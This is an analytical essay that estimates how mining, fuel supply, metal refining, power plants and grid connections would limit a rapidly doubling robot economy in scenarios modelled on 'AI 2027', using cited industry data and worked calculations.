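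Collecting nodules requires no drilling or blasting. Vehicles suck them up and pump them to a ship. As of 2025, nobody had mined them commercially, and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, had not finished its rules. The United States is not a member, and in April 2025 its government moved to speed up permits under American law. This legal uncertainty would probably matter less to the zones in *AI 2027*, where ordinary rules do not apply.

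### Oil, gas and coal

A robot economy keeps the metal it mines in its machines but uses up the fuel it burns. To estimate how much fuel growth would take, Binder calculates what share of past extraction went into building the present economy. About a quarter of world output goes into investment, and the industries involved use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average. Binder estimates that 500 billion barrels of oil, roughly a third of all the oil burned so far, went into building the capital that exists today.

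A second economy would need another 500 billion barrels, plus oil for transport and other uses during construction, for a total of 700 to 1,000 billion. Producers could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels with current methods. The table gives the same estimate for larger economies. Its coal row and last oil figure extend Binder's method.

| | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Use for one more economy | Use for four more | Use for nine more |
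|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 700–1,000 | 2,500–3,500 | 5,600–7,900 |
| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 75 | 300 | 675 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | over 9,600 | 260 | 1,040 | 2,340 |

There is enough oil to build one more economy of today's size, but not four. Costs would rise well before the oil ran out, as production moved from onshore wells in the Middle East, which break even at $27 a barrel, to Canadian oil sands at $65 and Arctic oil at $90. There is enough gas to build nine more economies, but doing so would nearly exhaust it. Coal resources are large enough for many more, though mines would have to go deeper.

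Oil is a less strict limit than it appears, because an economy that runs short of it can switch to electricity or other fuels at extra cost. Electric motors can replace diesel engines in trucks and excavators, and chemical plants can turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, as South Africa has done for decades.

Planners who cared about the climate would have to switch from all three fuels to solar or nuclear power long before the fuels ran out. At typical emission factors, the fuel for one more economy would release about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, close to thirty years of present emissions, and warm the planet by about 0.5°C. Nine more economies would add more than 4°C. In the yearly case, if coal supplied all the robots' energy at the end of 2032, it would release 19 to 48 billion tonnes a year, compared with about 38 billion from all fossil fuels today.

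### Would depletion stop the growth?

The most serious argument that ore and fuel would run short comes from geology. Optimists point to two centuries in which industry always found new deposits or substitutes. Skinner replies that this record proves little, because there has never yet been a real worldwide shortage of any material. When one comes, it might be too abrupt for technology to adapt in time.

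Fast growth strengthens this worry. An economy growing at 3% a year takes over twenty years to go from five times today's size to ten times, while one that doubles every year takes one year. If ore grades approached the barrier during that year, engineers would have to invent a new way to extract copper, or redesign most electrical equipment, and build the plants on a larger scale than today's whole industry.

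Others argue that the world lacks the resources for an economy thirty times today's size. They would be right about oil, and almost certainly about copper, if the economy kept using materials as it does now. But even an economy that stopped growing at three times today's size would be far larger than the one in the yearly case at the end of 2032.

Authors who expect explosive growth have not always dealt with resource limits. *The Industrial Explosion* sets them aside for simplicity when it discusses a constant growth rate for robots, but Binder includes them. Binder uses an input-output model, built from tables of what each American industry buys from every other, to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow. Binder then raises the amount of capital that mining needs and recalculates the rate.

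Without depletion, the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year and doubles every ten and a half months. If copper and similar metals needed two to three times as much capital, and iron 1.5 times as much, Binder estimates that the growth rate would fall by about 0.02, which would lengthen the doubling time by just over a week. The model's results for single industries suggest a smaller reduction, nearer 0.01. Oil and gas matter far more. If they needed five times as much capital, the economy would take more than fourteen months to double.

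Even large increases in the cost of metals have little effect on the economy as a whole, because mining is a small part of it. Binder puts mining at about 1% of American output. If the robot stock doubles every year, each new robot requires about $5,000 to $16,000 of investment in new copper mines at today's prices, or up to $54,000 at the ore grades expected in an economy ten times larger. A robot working around the clock at $30 an hour would earn $54,000 in two and a half months.

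The calculation includes the extra capital needed for poorer ores but not the extra energy. This omission is minor for the grades in question. In the low estimate, even if the electricity needed for copper rose 3.3-fold, the energy used to make the materials needed for each robot would rise only from 25 MWh to about 29 MWh. The omission would be serious beyond the barrier, where energy would be the main cost of copper.

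Depletion is thus a weak objection to the first few doublings but a much stronger one after the robot stock passes several billion. More accurate resource estimates would not shift that point much. If copper resources were twice as large as Flanagan reports, they would run out one year later in the yearly case and three months later in the fast case.

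## How fast can mines, smelters and steelworks be opened?

A copper mine takes about 17 years on average from discovery to first output, but construction takes only two or three of those years. Smelters and steelworks usually take one to four years to build, so mines are the slower part of the metal supply. In the yearly case, the robot economy's demand alone would outgrow the world's projected supply of copper, steel and aluminium between mid-2030 and early 2032. Until then, most of its metal would have to come from other users.

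### Where the years go

A mine begins with a discovery, usually a drill hole that hits ore. Geologists then drill many more holes to measure the deposit, and engineers study whether a mine there would be profitable. The owner applies for permits and looks for money before construction starts.

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), the latest edition of S&P Global's yearly study of lead times, finds that 232 mines and projects take an average of 16 years from discovery to first output. The 203 that have opened took 14 years on average, and the 29 that haven't will take nearly 30 if they open on their expected dates. Copper takes longer than most metals, at 17.5 years (S&P Global, 2026).

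*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) splits the average development time into stages for mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. The last row of the table is a typical range for large mines and does not come from that study.

| Years | Copper (34 mines) | Nickel (13 mines) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, studies and most permits | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Financing, remaining permits and the decision to build | 1.4 | 2.6 |
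| Construction | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Total to first output | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Climb to full output | 1–3 more | 1–3 more |

The zones in *AI 2027* could skip most of the first two rows, because geologists have already drilled many deposits that nobody has mined and the usual permit rules do not apply in the zones. If the planners ordered a copper mine in mid-2028 and construction took the usual 2.4 years, the mine would open around the end of 2030 and reach full output between 2031 and 2033. During construction, the robot stock would grow fivefold if it doubled every year, and almost 800-fold if it doubled every three months.

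### What the averages hide

An average that counts only opened mines leaves out stalled projects. The original sample included only three American mines, which took an average of 13 years to open, less than mines in Canada or Australia. When Bonakdarpour and colleagues added ten American projects that had not opened, the average rose to almost 29 years. Even this figure is optimistic, because they assumed that projects without a start date would open in 2030.

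The average also includes a lot of waiting. At the Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines, 12 years passed between the end of the engineering studies and first output, according to S&P Global. The project changed owners several times, and the owners had trouble raising money. A buyer who needed the nickel urgently and could pay for it would have removed most of that delay.

*From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives a lead time of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s, but it would be misleading to take this trend at face value.

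However, the 2026 edition covers only mines discovered since 1990, and the 2025 edition probably used a similar cut-off. A mine discovered after 1990 that opened before 2000 cannot have taken more than ten years, so the comparison leaves out the slower mines that opened in the 1990s. Lead times have probably grown, but by less than a factor of three.

### Slow mines and fast ones

Bystrinskoye, a copper mine in eastern Russia, is among the slowest on record to open. S&P Global reports that the deposit was discovered in 1986, the owners completed the feasibility study in 2011, and the mine opened in 2018. Securing funds from Norilsk Nickel, Chinese investors and the Russian government took most of the last seven years. The Resolution copper project in Arizona may take even longer. Its deposit was discovered in 1995, and Manalo reports that the mine might open in the mid-2030s. Native American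 tribes consider the site sacred, and federal agencies have paused and withdrawn permits. The deposit is also a kilometre deep, so construction will take longer than usual.

At Kakula, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the mining company Ivanhoe hit rich copper ore in early 2016 and produced its first concentrate in May 2021. It already knew the area, having found the neighbouring Kamoa deposit in 2008. Output from the joint mine rose unusually quickly, from about 106,000 tonnes in 2021 to 333,000 in 2022. The small DeGrussa mine in Western Australia took only about three years from discovery to production. Both deposits had several times the copper grade of a typical new mine, and few deposits like that remain.

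Expanding an operating mine avoids most of the exploration. At Cerro Verde in Peru, the mining company Freeport got environmental approval for an expansion at the end of 2012 and started the new mill in September 2015. The expansion tripled the site's ore-processing capacity and added about 270,000 tonnes of copper a year, enough for 0.3 to 0.8 million robots and their supporting capital. Expansions make up 48% of the new copper supply in S&P Global's project pipeline. But according to *Acid test*, a Mining.com article about the IEA's 2026 minerals outlook, their capital cost per tonne has risen by 65% since 2020, to about the level of a new mine.

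Indonesia's nickel industry grew faster than these copper projects would suggest. The government banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020, so foreign companies that wanted the ore had to smelt it in Indonesia. Chinese companies built industrial parks with their own ports and coal power stations, and reused the same furnace design many times. At Weda Bay, construction began in August 2018 and the first furnace produced metal in April 2020. Indonesian smelters made roughly 100,000 tonnes of nickel in 2016 and 1.5 million in 2024, so output doubled about every two years.

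Geology made this easier because the ore is soft and lies near the surface. Geologists had also known about much of it for decades, and Weda Bay had gone about twenty years without an investor. Most undeveloped copper ore is deeper and harder, and has to be concentrated in a large mill.

### Plants go up faster than mines

Companies can build a smelter from a standard design on almost any flat site with power and transport. Freeport broke ground on a large copper smelter at Manyar, Indonesia, in October 2021 and finished construction in June 2024, although a fire delayed the first copper until July 2025. Emirates Aluminium began building its Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi in 2007 and made its first metal in December 2009. The Chinese steelmaker Baosteel started main construction of its Zhanjiang steelworks in May 2013 and lit the first blast furnace in September 2015. Chinese builders have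 finished some aluminium smelters in about a year.

Permits and lawsuits would make this slower in most Western countries. Even so, copper smelting capacity has grown faster than the mines' output of concentrate. S&P Global finds that companies added 8 million tonnes of smelting capacity in ten years, while concentrate production rose by 3 million. The IEA reports that smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025 and those in China at around 85%, which left 6 to 7 million tonnes of capacity idle. Smelters compete so hard for concentrate that the standard fee for processing it fell to zero in 2026.

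A robot economy could therefore build copper smelters quickly and still get no extra copper from them.

### China's steel boom

The largest fast expansion of any metal industry took place in China after 2000. Chinese mills made about 128 million tonnes of steel in 2000, 275 million in 2004, 512 million in 2008 and 1,065 million in 2020. The doubling time is the length of each period divided by the number of doublings in it:

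doubling time = years ÷ log₂(final output ÷ initial output).

This gives doubling times of 3.6 years for 2000 to 2004, 4.5 years for 2004 to 2008 and 11.4 years for 2008 to 2020. In 2005, one of the fastest years, output grew by a little under 30%, which would double it in about 2.7 years if sustained. Chinese aluminium output grew almost as fast, from 2.8 million tonnes in 2000 to about 16 million in 2010, doubling roughly every four years.

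These figures show what a large country has done, which may be well short of what is possible. Chinese steel mills built only as much capacity as they expected to use, and nobody was trying to double output every year. But the mills also relied on imported ore, which a robot economy of comparable size would lack. China's iron ore imports rose from 70 million tonnes in 2000 to almost 690 million in 2011, mostly from Australia and Brazil. Mines there could not keep up with demand, and ore prices rose about tenfold.

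In its best years, China raised its annual steel output by about 80 million tonnes. In the yearly case, the robot economy would have to add 1 to 3 billion tonnes in 2031 alone, 12 to 36 times as much.

### What the copper pipeline will deliver

Copper mines produced about 23 million tonnes in 2025. In April 2026 the intergovernmental International Copper Study Group forecast that output would grow 1.6% in 2026 and 2.3% in 2027, according to JM Financial Services' *Market Speaks* (2026). Canadian Mining Journal's *Chile copper outlook worsens as price forecast rises* (2026) reports that Chile's copper commission has since cut its production forecasts for Chile, the world's largest producer.

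S&P Global expects mine output to peak at 27 million tonnes in 2030 and fall to 22 million by 2040, as old mines run down. The forecast includes early-stage projects but counts only 40% of their planned output, because many will never open.

The IEA is more pessimistic about 2035. Its 2025 outlook projected that copper mine output would peak near 24 million tonnes in 2028–29 and fall below 19 million by 2035, according to The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*. The 2026 edition narrowed the expected shortfall from about 30% to 25%, which implies output of roughly 20 million tonnes in 2035. *Acid test* lists the main improvements: almost 650,000 tonnes a year from the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia, up to 350,000 from Russia, almost 300,000 from Peru and 200,000 from Canada. Together they would supply enough copper for 1.4 to 4.3 million robots a year.

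Accidents can cancel out gains of this size. Disruptions cut copper output by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, more than 6% of mine production. A deadly mudflow hit the Grasberg mine in Indonesia that September, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Grasberg supply shock to plunge refined copper market into deficit in 2026* put the loss at 591,000 tonnes by the end of 2026. Flooding left production at Kamoa-Kakula almost a third below the company's plans. In Panama, First Quantum had invested $11 billion in the Cobre Panama mine, which closed in November 2023 after the Supreme Court struck down its contract.

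Sulphuric acid was another problem in 2026. More than 15% of newly mined copper comes from plants that dissolve it out of the ore with acid. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February cut off much of the sulphur used to make acid, and China banned acid exports from May.

In the short term, the refined copper market may still have a small surplus. Reuters' *Global refined copper market to swing to surplus in 2026, group says* (2026) reported a forecast surplus of 377,000 tonnes for 2027, partly because of slower demand and more recycling. That would be enough copper for 0.4 to 1.1 million robots. Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026) reported a later forecast in which the surplus also grows as new smelters open.

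### When demand passes supply

The next table compares total demand from the robot economy with projected world supply. The copper supply figure is S&P Global's mine forecast for 2030 plus about 6 million tonnes of recycled metal. The table assumes that steel output stays at today's level and aluminium output grows only slightly because China caps its smelting capacity. The earlier date in each range uses the high estimate of metal per robot, and the later date uses the low one.

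| | Projected supply in 2030 | Slow | Yearly | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 33 million t | Not by end of 2030 | Mid-2030 to end of 2031 | End of 2028 to March 2029 |
| Steel | 1.9 billion t | Not by end of 2030 | Mid-2030 to end of 2031 | End of 2028 to March 2029 |
| Aluminium | 78 million t | Not by end of 2030 | Mid-2030 to early 2032 | End of 2028 to April 2029 |

At those dates, nothing would be left for other users. If they kept buying as much copper as they do today, only about 5 million tonnes of the 2030 supply would remain, enough for 5 to 14 million robots a year. S&P Global expects growth in ordinary demand to take nearly all of those 5 million tonnes. The yearly case starts with 12 million robots a year at the end of 2028, so its planners would have to divert copper from other users almost immediately.

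### Metal for the first few years

While new mines are under construction, the robot economy could get metal from several other sources. The table gives rough amounts and how many robots each could equip, counting only the metal named in that row. A robot needs all three metals, so the rows cannot be added together.

| Source | Extra metal | Robots it could equip |
|---|---|---|
| Idle steelworks | 600 million t of steel a year | 10–30 million a year |
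| Idle aluminium smelters | 5 million t a year | 2–7 million a year |
| Copper scrap that now goes to waste | 7 million t a year | 7–20 million a year |
| Copper stockpiles | 3 million t, once | 3–9 million, once |
| Richer ore at open copper mines | 2.3 million t a year | 2–7 million a year |
| Half the copper that others now use | 14 million t a year | 13–40 million a year |
| Half the steel that others now use | 950 million t a year | 16–48 million a year |
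| Half the aluminium that others now use | 36 million t a year | 16–48 million a year |

Using all the spare steelmaking capacity would take almost a billion tonnes of extra iron ore a year. Iron mines have much less spare capacity than steelworks, so ore supply would limit how much more steel could be made. Many aluminium smelters stand idle because their electricity costs too much. The Middle East, which makes about 8% of the world's aluminium, also cut production in 2026 because of the conflict there. The stockpile figure is a guess because China keeps the size of its state copper reserve secret.

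Existing mines can raise output for a while by processing their richest ore first. A mill can grind only so much rock a day, so its copper output rises and falls with the ore grade. Crux Investor's *Copper Mine Supply Peaks in 2030 Even as Prices Set Records* reports that the grade of ore going to the mills at Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, is falling from 0.90% to about 0.70%, and that the owner, BHP, expects output to drop by around a quarter, to 0.9 to 1 million tonnes a year. The table assumes that mines everywhere could raise their grade by a tenth for a few years. High prices would also make poorer ore profitable, but sending it to a mill that was already full would reduce output.

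By far the largest source of metal is what other buyers would have bought. At $14,000 a tonne, close to the price in September 2026, the copper for one robot and its supporting capital costs about $5,000 to $15,000. Even at five times that price, a robot earning $30 an hour would recover the cost in one to four months. Few builders or car makers could pay as much. Governments can also order metal to be diverted from other uses, as the United States did in 1942 when it stopped civilian car production. The following year, the US Mint made pennies from steel to save copper.

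Taking half of all metal would be a severe shock in peacetime. About half of the world's steel goes into buildings and infrastructure, so taking that much steel would be roughly like stopping all construction for people.

With half of today's metal and the smaller sources, the robot economy could add very roughly 16 to 50 million robots a year, depending on how much metal each robot needs. In the yearly case, output passes the low end of that range in mid-2029 and the high end at the end of 2030. Copper mines ordered in mid-2028 would open around the end of 2030, which could be just in time at the low estimate of metal per robot but more than a year late at the high estimate. In the fast case, output is already near the top of the range at the end of 2028, and no new mine could open soon enough to help.

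At the low estimate, robot production at the end of 2032 would need new mines to supply about 45 million tonnes of copper a year beyond what these sources provide, or 36 times the Escondida mine's 2026 output. Building them would cost about $1 trillion at today's prices for new mines, more than three times the investment the IEA thinks copper mining and refining need through 2040.

Replacing four-fifths of the copper in the supporting capital with aluminium would remove most of this problem. At the low estimate, copper demand at the end of 2032 would fall to about 15 million tonnes a year, which existing mines and scrap could supply. Aluminium demand would rise to 2.4 times current output, but smelters are quick to build and bauxite mines can grow fast. Guinea's bauxite output rose from about 20 million tonnes in 2015 to nearly 150 million in 2024, doubling about every three years.

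Iron ore would be harder to replace. Simandou, a huge deposit in Guinea, shipped its first ore in late 2025, almost thirty years after exploration began. Disputes over ownership and financing took up most of that time, while the main construction, including more than 600 km of railway, took about three years. At full output, its 120 million tonnes of ore a year will contain about 78 million tonnes of iron, enough for 1.3 to 3.9 million robots. Even if other users gave up half their steel, the yearly case would need nearly forty more mines of that size by the end of 2032, so construction on all of them would have to start by the end of 2029.

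## How fast can power plants and grids be added?

In 2025 China built enough power plants to supply about 120 gigawatts (GW) around the clock, and the United States built enough for about 12 GW. In the yearly-doubling case, the robot economy would need 240 to 500 GW at the end of 2030 and four times as much two years later. Building power plants is often quicker than connecting them to the grid. A solar farm can go up in less than a year, but a large transformer can take up to four years to arrive and a new high-voltage line usually takes seven or more.

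A zone with its own solar panels and batteries doesn't need long transmission lines, so its growth depends mainly on how fast factories can make panels and batteries.

### From the power plant to the factory

Most power plants generate electricity at less than 30,000 volts. A step-up transformer next to the plant raises this to several hundred thousand volts, because high voltage wastes less power over long distances. The power in a line is its voltage times its current, but the heat lost in the wire depends on the square of the current:

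loss = current² × resistance.

At ten times the voltage, a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy. At the far end, substations lower the voltage in steps until factory machines can use it. A new plant can't supply the factory until all of this equipment is in place.

| Link | Typical time | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large battery | 1–2 years | Permits and connection |
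| Solar or wind farm | 1–5 years | Permits and connection |
| Gas turbine ordered now | 4–5 years | Full order books |
| Nuclear plant | 5–6 years in China, 10 or more in the West | Construction |
| Large transformer | 1–4 years | Full order books |
| High-voltage cable | 2–3 years, over 5 for direct current | Full order books |
| New high-voltage line | 7 years or more | Permits |

The figures for solar, wind and new lines come from the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), and those for cables from the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). Batteries can be built much faster when the buyer is in a hurry. In 2017 Tesla finished a 100 MW battery in South Australia within 100 days of signing the connection agreement. Nuclear plants take much longer. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took a little over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation.

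Estimates of waiting times for transformers vary widely. The IEA's survey of manufacturers found waits of up to four years for large transformers, and pv magazine (2026) gives the same upper figure for the United States. According to Power Magazine, American buyers in mid-2025 waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for a step-up unit. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of over 12 months for most units and over 24 months for the largest. Rystad covers several regions, and the American market is probably tighter than most.

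Rystad also expects manufacturers to open factories in 2026 that can make nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformers a year, enough to change the voltage of almost 200 GW once. But electricity usually passes through at least three large transformers on its way from a power plant to a factory, so this output would serve about 65 GW of new power plants a year.

As with mines, most of the delay in building power lines comes before construction. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power 885 km from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years on planning and permits before construction began in September 2023. In *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected the wind farm that SunZia serves to start commercial operation in 2026. China built a 12 GW line almost four times as long, from Changji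 in Xinjiang to Guquan in Anhui, in about three years, starting in January 2016.

Zones that waive permits might therefore get a long transmission line in about three years. If the robot stock doubles every year, it grows eightfold in that time, so planners would have to size the line for a zone that is still mostly unbuilt.

### Gas turbines

A gas power plant burns gas in a turbine much like a jet engine, which spins a generator. It can run day and night and needs little land. It would otherwise be the obvious choice for a zone that needs power quickly, but three companies make most of the large turbines, and they have sold years of production in advance.

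GE Vernova, the largest gas turbine maker, had 116 GW of orders and reservations in mid-2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Only 53 GW of that were firm orders, and the rest were reservations for production slots, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Nine months earlier the total was 62 GW, according to GE Vernova. Jaffe (2026) puts the backlogs of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi at 69 GW and 35 GW. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy has no free slots before its 2028 financial year and that 2029 and 2030 are filling quickly.

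The three backlogs total 220 GW. If the zones took all these turbines and ran them 85% of the time, they would get about 190 GW of constant supply. The yearly case needs more than that at the end of 2030, even at the low estimate.

Turbine manufacturers are slowly adding capacity. GE Vernova was on track to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026 and aims for 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At that pace, its output would double in about seven years. Manufacturers are cautious because American turbine orders collapsed after a boom around 2000 and left them with idle factories. If a government guaranteed to buy every turbine, output would probably grow faster than these plans suggest. That growth would still have to wait for new foundries, because turbine blades must survive gas hotter than their melting point and few suppliers can cast them.

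### Waiting for a connection

A finished power plant also needs permission to use the grid. The grid operator first studies whether existing lines can carry the extra power and which upgrades the developer must pay for. When a developer gives up late in the process, the operator may have to redo the studies for other projects.

*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's yearly report on these connection queues, found that the typical American plant finished in 2024 had taken 55 months from request to operation, up from 22 months in 2008. The 2026 edition puts the wait at more than five years, according to the American Public Power Association. The wait may have shortened since then. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 in 2025. Rand and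 colleagues also find that grid-connection studies usually take longest for wind farms, while recent gas plants and batteries have got through them faster.

At the end of 2025, developers had asked to connect 2,061 GW of plants and batteries to the grid, far more than the country's existing fleet. A robot economy could not count on most of this capacity, because most of the projects will never be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025.

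Much of the delay comes from the rules for connecting plants to the grid. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, lets a plant connect without first paying for upgrades to the wider grid, and tells the plant to cut output when the lines are full. Rand and colleagues find that projects there reach a connection agreement in about 23 months, compared with 35 months for similar service elsewhere.

The IEA estimates that flexible contracts of this kind, together with better use of existing lines, could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the projects now waiting worldwide. Many of the technical measures take one to three years. Replacing the wires on an existing line takes only three to four years and can raise its capacity by 50 to 100%. If all the added projects were solar and wind, they would supply very roughly 200 to 300 GW on average.

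### What China and the United States add in a year

China added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026), which cites the country's National Energy Administration. Newswav's *China's renewable energy boom sets new record in 2025* reports that about 93 GW of the total came from coal and gas plants, 75% more than the year before. In the United States, the EIA counts 53 GW of large new projects, including 15 GW of batteries. Small solar systems, mostly on roofs, added another 6 GW, according to GreentechLead's *US Renewable Energy Hits 26% of Electricity in 2025*.

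These totals overstate what the new plants can supply, because a solar panel reaches its rated output only around noon on a clear day. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar made up 47% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22% of its electricity that year. The table assumes that Chinese solar farms average 13% of their rated output, wind farms 23%, and coal and gas plants 48%. The American figures are 23% for large solar farms, 16% for rooftop solar, 34% for wind and 55% for gas.

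| Added in 2025 | China: capacity | China: average output | United States: capacity | United States: average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 41 GW | 33 GW | 7 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 27 GW | 6 GW | 2 GW |
| Coal, gas and other | 109 GW | 51 GW | 5 GW | 3 GW |
| Batteries | not included | none | 15 GW | none |
| Total | 543 GW | about 120 GW | 59 GW | about 12 GW |

American statistics count batteries as capacity, but batteries only move electricity from one hour to another. In China, fossil fuel plants made up about a sixth of the new capacity and well over a third of its average output. If the new Chinese coal and gas plants ran 85% of the time, the total average output would rise to about 150 GW.

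The next table shows the electricity demand of each case divided by these additions, assuming that all power from new plants goes to the robots. No government is likely to arrange this.

| | Constant supply needed | Years of China's 2025 additions | Years of American 2025 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, end of 2030 | 43–99 GW | under 1 | 4–8 |
| Yearly, end of 2030 | 240–500 GW | 2–4 | 20–42 |
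| Yearly, end of 2032 | 980–2,000 GW | 8–17 | 82–165 |
| Yearly, end of 2034 | 3,900–8,000 GW | 32–67 | 320–670 |
| Fast, end of 2029 | 3,300–8,200 GW | 28–68 | 280–680 |
| Fast, mid-2030 | 13,000–33,000 GW | 110–270 | 1,100–2,700 |

Construction can speed up. China's yearly solar additions rose from 87 GW in 2022 to 315 GW in 2025, doubling about every 1.6 years. No large country has expanded a source of electricity faster at such a scale, but this is still slower than the growth of demand in the yearly case. Sometime between mid-2029 and mid-2030, the robots' demand in the yearly case would start growing by more each year than China's 2025 additions could supply. In the fast case, demand at the end of 2028 would already be growing 5 to 12 times as fast as those additions could supply.

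Chinese solar construction has since slowed. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) gives 1,330 GW of solar capacity at the end of October 2026, up 16.3% in a year, which means China added only about 186 GW. Construction slowed because demand was weak and solar power prices fell. This left panel factories with much idle capacity, which would help if a robot economy suddenly needed panels.

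### Power from existing plants

China's power plants are also idle much of the time. Yicai reports that they averaged 2,406 hours at full output in the first ten months of 2026, a third of that period and 214 hours fewer than a year earlier. Generation rose only 1.8% over those months, while capacity grew nearly 11%.

According to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), fossil fuel plants made up 39.6% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1,540 GW. They run at about 48% of full output. Raising that to 75% would supply another 416 GW, or 3,600 TWh a year. In the yearly case, this would be enough to power the whole robot economy until sometime between autumn 2030 and autumn 2031.

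The extra generation would require about 1.5 billion tonnes of coal a year, nearly a third of what China now mines. Some of the idle plants are needed to meet peak demand in summer and winter, so the zones would have to use less power on those days. Many of the plants are also far from any likely factory site. With those limits, the usable capacity may be closer to half. But even 200 GW would allow time to build new plants, much as existing factories and metal supplies do for the first robots.

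The United States has less spare capacity. In 2025, researchers at Duke University calculated that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, at the times when supply was tightest. The robot economy would need 60 to 125 GW at the end of 2028, when the yearly case begins.

### What the data centre boom shows about urgency

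AI companies already want electricity urgently and can pay almost any price for it, so their recent experience is a reasonable test of how fast the zones could add power.

The fastest data centre projects have brought their own power plants. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began training at its Colossus data centre in Memphis in July 2024, after converting an old factory in about four months. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and used Tesla batteries to smooth the supply. By spring 2025 it had up to 35 turbines there, with a capacity of about 420 MW, and in May 2025 it got a 150 MW grid connection. That same year, Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that turn gas into electricity without burning it, got a system running for an Oracle data centre in 55 days.

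Batteries can also shorten the wait for a grid connection. Aligned Data Centers agreed in 2025 to pay for a 31 MW battery beside a site in the Pacific Northwest. The battery covers the few hours when the local grid is full, so the utility can connect the site years earlier than if it had to upgrade the grid first.

Companies that relied on the ordinary process have waited much longer. Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a data centre in Santa Clara, California. In November 2025 the finished building was still empty for lack of power, as was a neighbouring one owned by Stack Infrastructure. The city's utility expects to complete its upgrades in 2028. In northern Virginia, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years.

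By December 2025, companies had asked to connect 226 GW of large new loads in Texas, 73% of it for data centres (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). Record demand on the Texas grid was about 86 GW. Many of the requests are speculative, since a company can ask several utilities about the same project.

A well-funded company in a hurry can thus bring a few hundred megawatts to one site within months. xAI did this by obtaining turbines that already existed, which not everyone can do at once. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova's average turbine price per kilowatt will be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, and that a fifth of its roughly 100 gas customers are data centre operators. A zone drawing 10 GW would need about 24 times xAI's turbine fleet in Memphis.

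The boom also shows how much a permit waiver might help. xAI ran its turbines in Memphis for about a year before the county approved 15 of them in July 2025, and it still faces legal trouble over turbines for its next site, in Mississippi. A special economic zone that waived these permits would avoid both problems.

### A zone with its own power

At the level of demand in the yearly case, an off-grid zone drawing a constant 10 GW would support 1.4 to 2.8 million robots and the industry that builds more of them.

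Masdar, a state-owned energy company in Abu Dhabi, is building 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries there to supply a constant 1 GW. It announced the project in January 2025, broke ground that October and plans to finish in 2027. In Gulf sunshine the panels should average about a quarter of their rated output, or 1.3 GW. The extra 0.3 GW covers battery losses and less sunny days. When full, the batteries can supply 1 GW for 19 hours.

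The first column below multiplies this design by ten. The second replaces a tenth of the energy with gas, so the solar farm can be smaller because it no longer has to be sized for the worst weeks of the year. Both columns assume typical metal use of 2.8 kg of copper and 8 kg of aluminium per kilowatt of panels, and 0.6 kg of copper and 0.7 kg of aluminium per kilowatt-hour of batteries.

| For a constant 10 GW | Solar and batteries | With a tenth from gas | First design as a share of world yearly output |
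|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 52 GW | 45 GW | 8% |
| Batteries | 190 GWh | 160 GWh | 10% |
| Land | 900 km² | 780 km² | – |
| Copper | 260,000 t | 220,000 t | 1% |
| Aluminium | 550,000 t | 470,000 t | 0.8% |
| Gas plants | none | up to 10 GW | – |

The share for panels is approximate. China installed more than half of the world's new solar in 2025, according to REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026), so the world total was at most about 630 GW.

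Adding gas saves little. The gas plants would supply only a tenth of the energy, but they would have to power nearly the whole zone once several cloudy days had drained the batteries. That could take 10 GW of turbines, half of GE Vernova's current yearly output, and they would stand idle most of the time. The zone could manage with fewer turbines if it paused some work in bad weather. Aluminium smelters are poor candidates for pausing because their metal begins to solidify after a few hours without power.

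The zone could also buy fewer batteries by doing more of its work during the day. But machines that stopped every night would each produce less, so the zone would need more machines.

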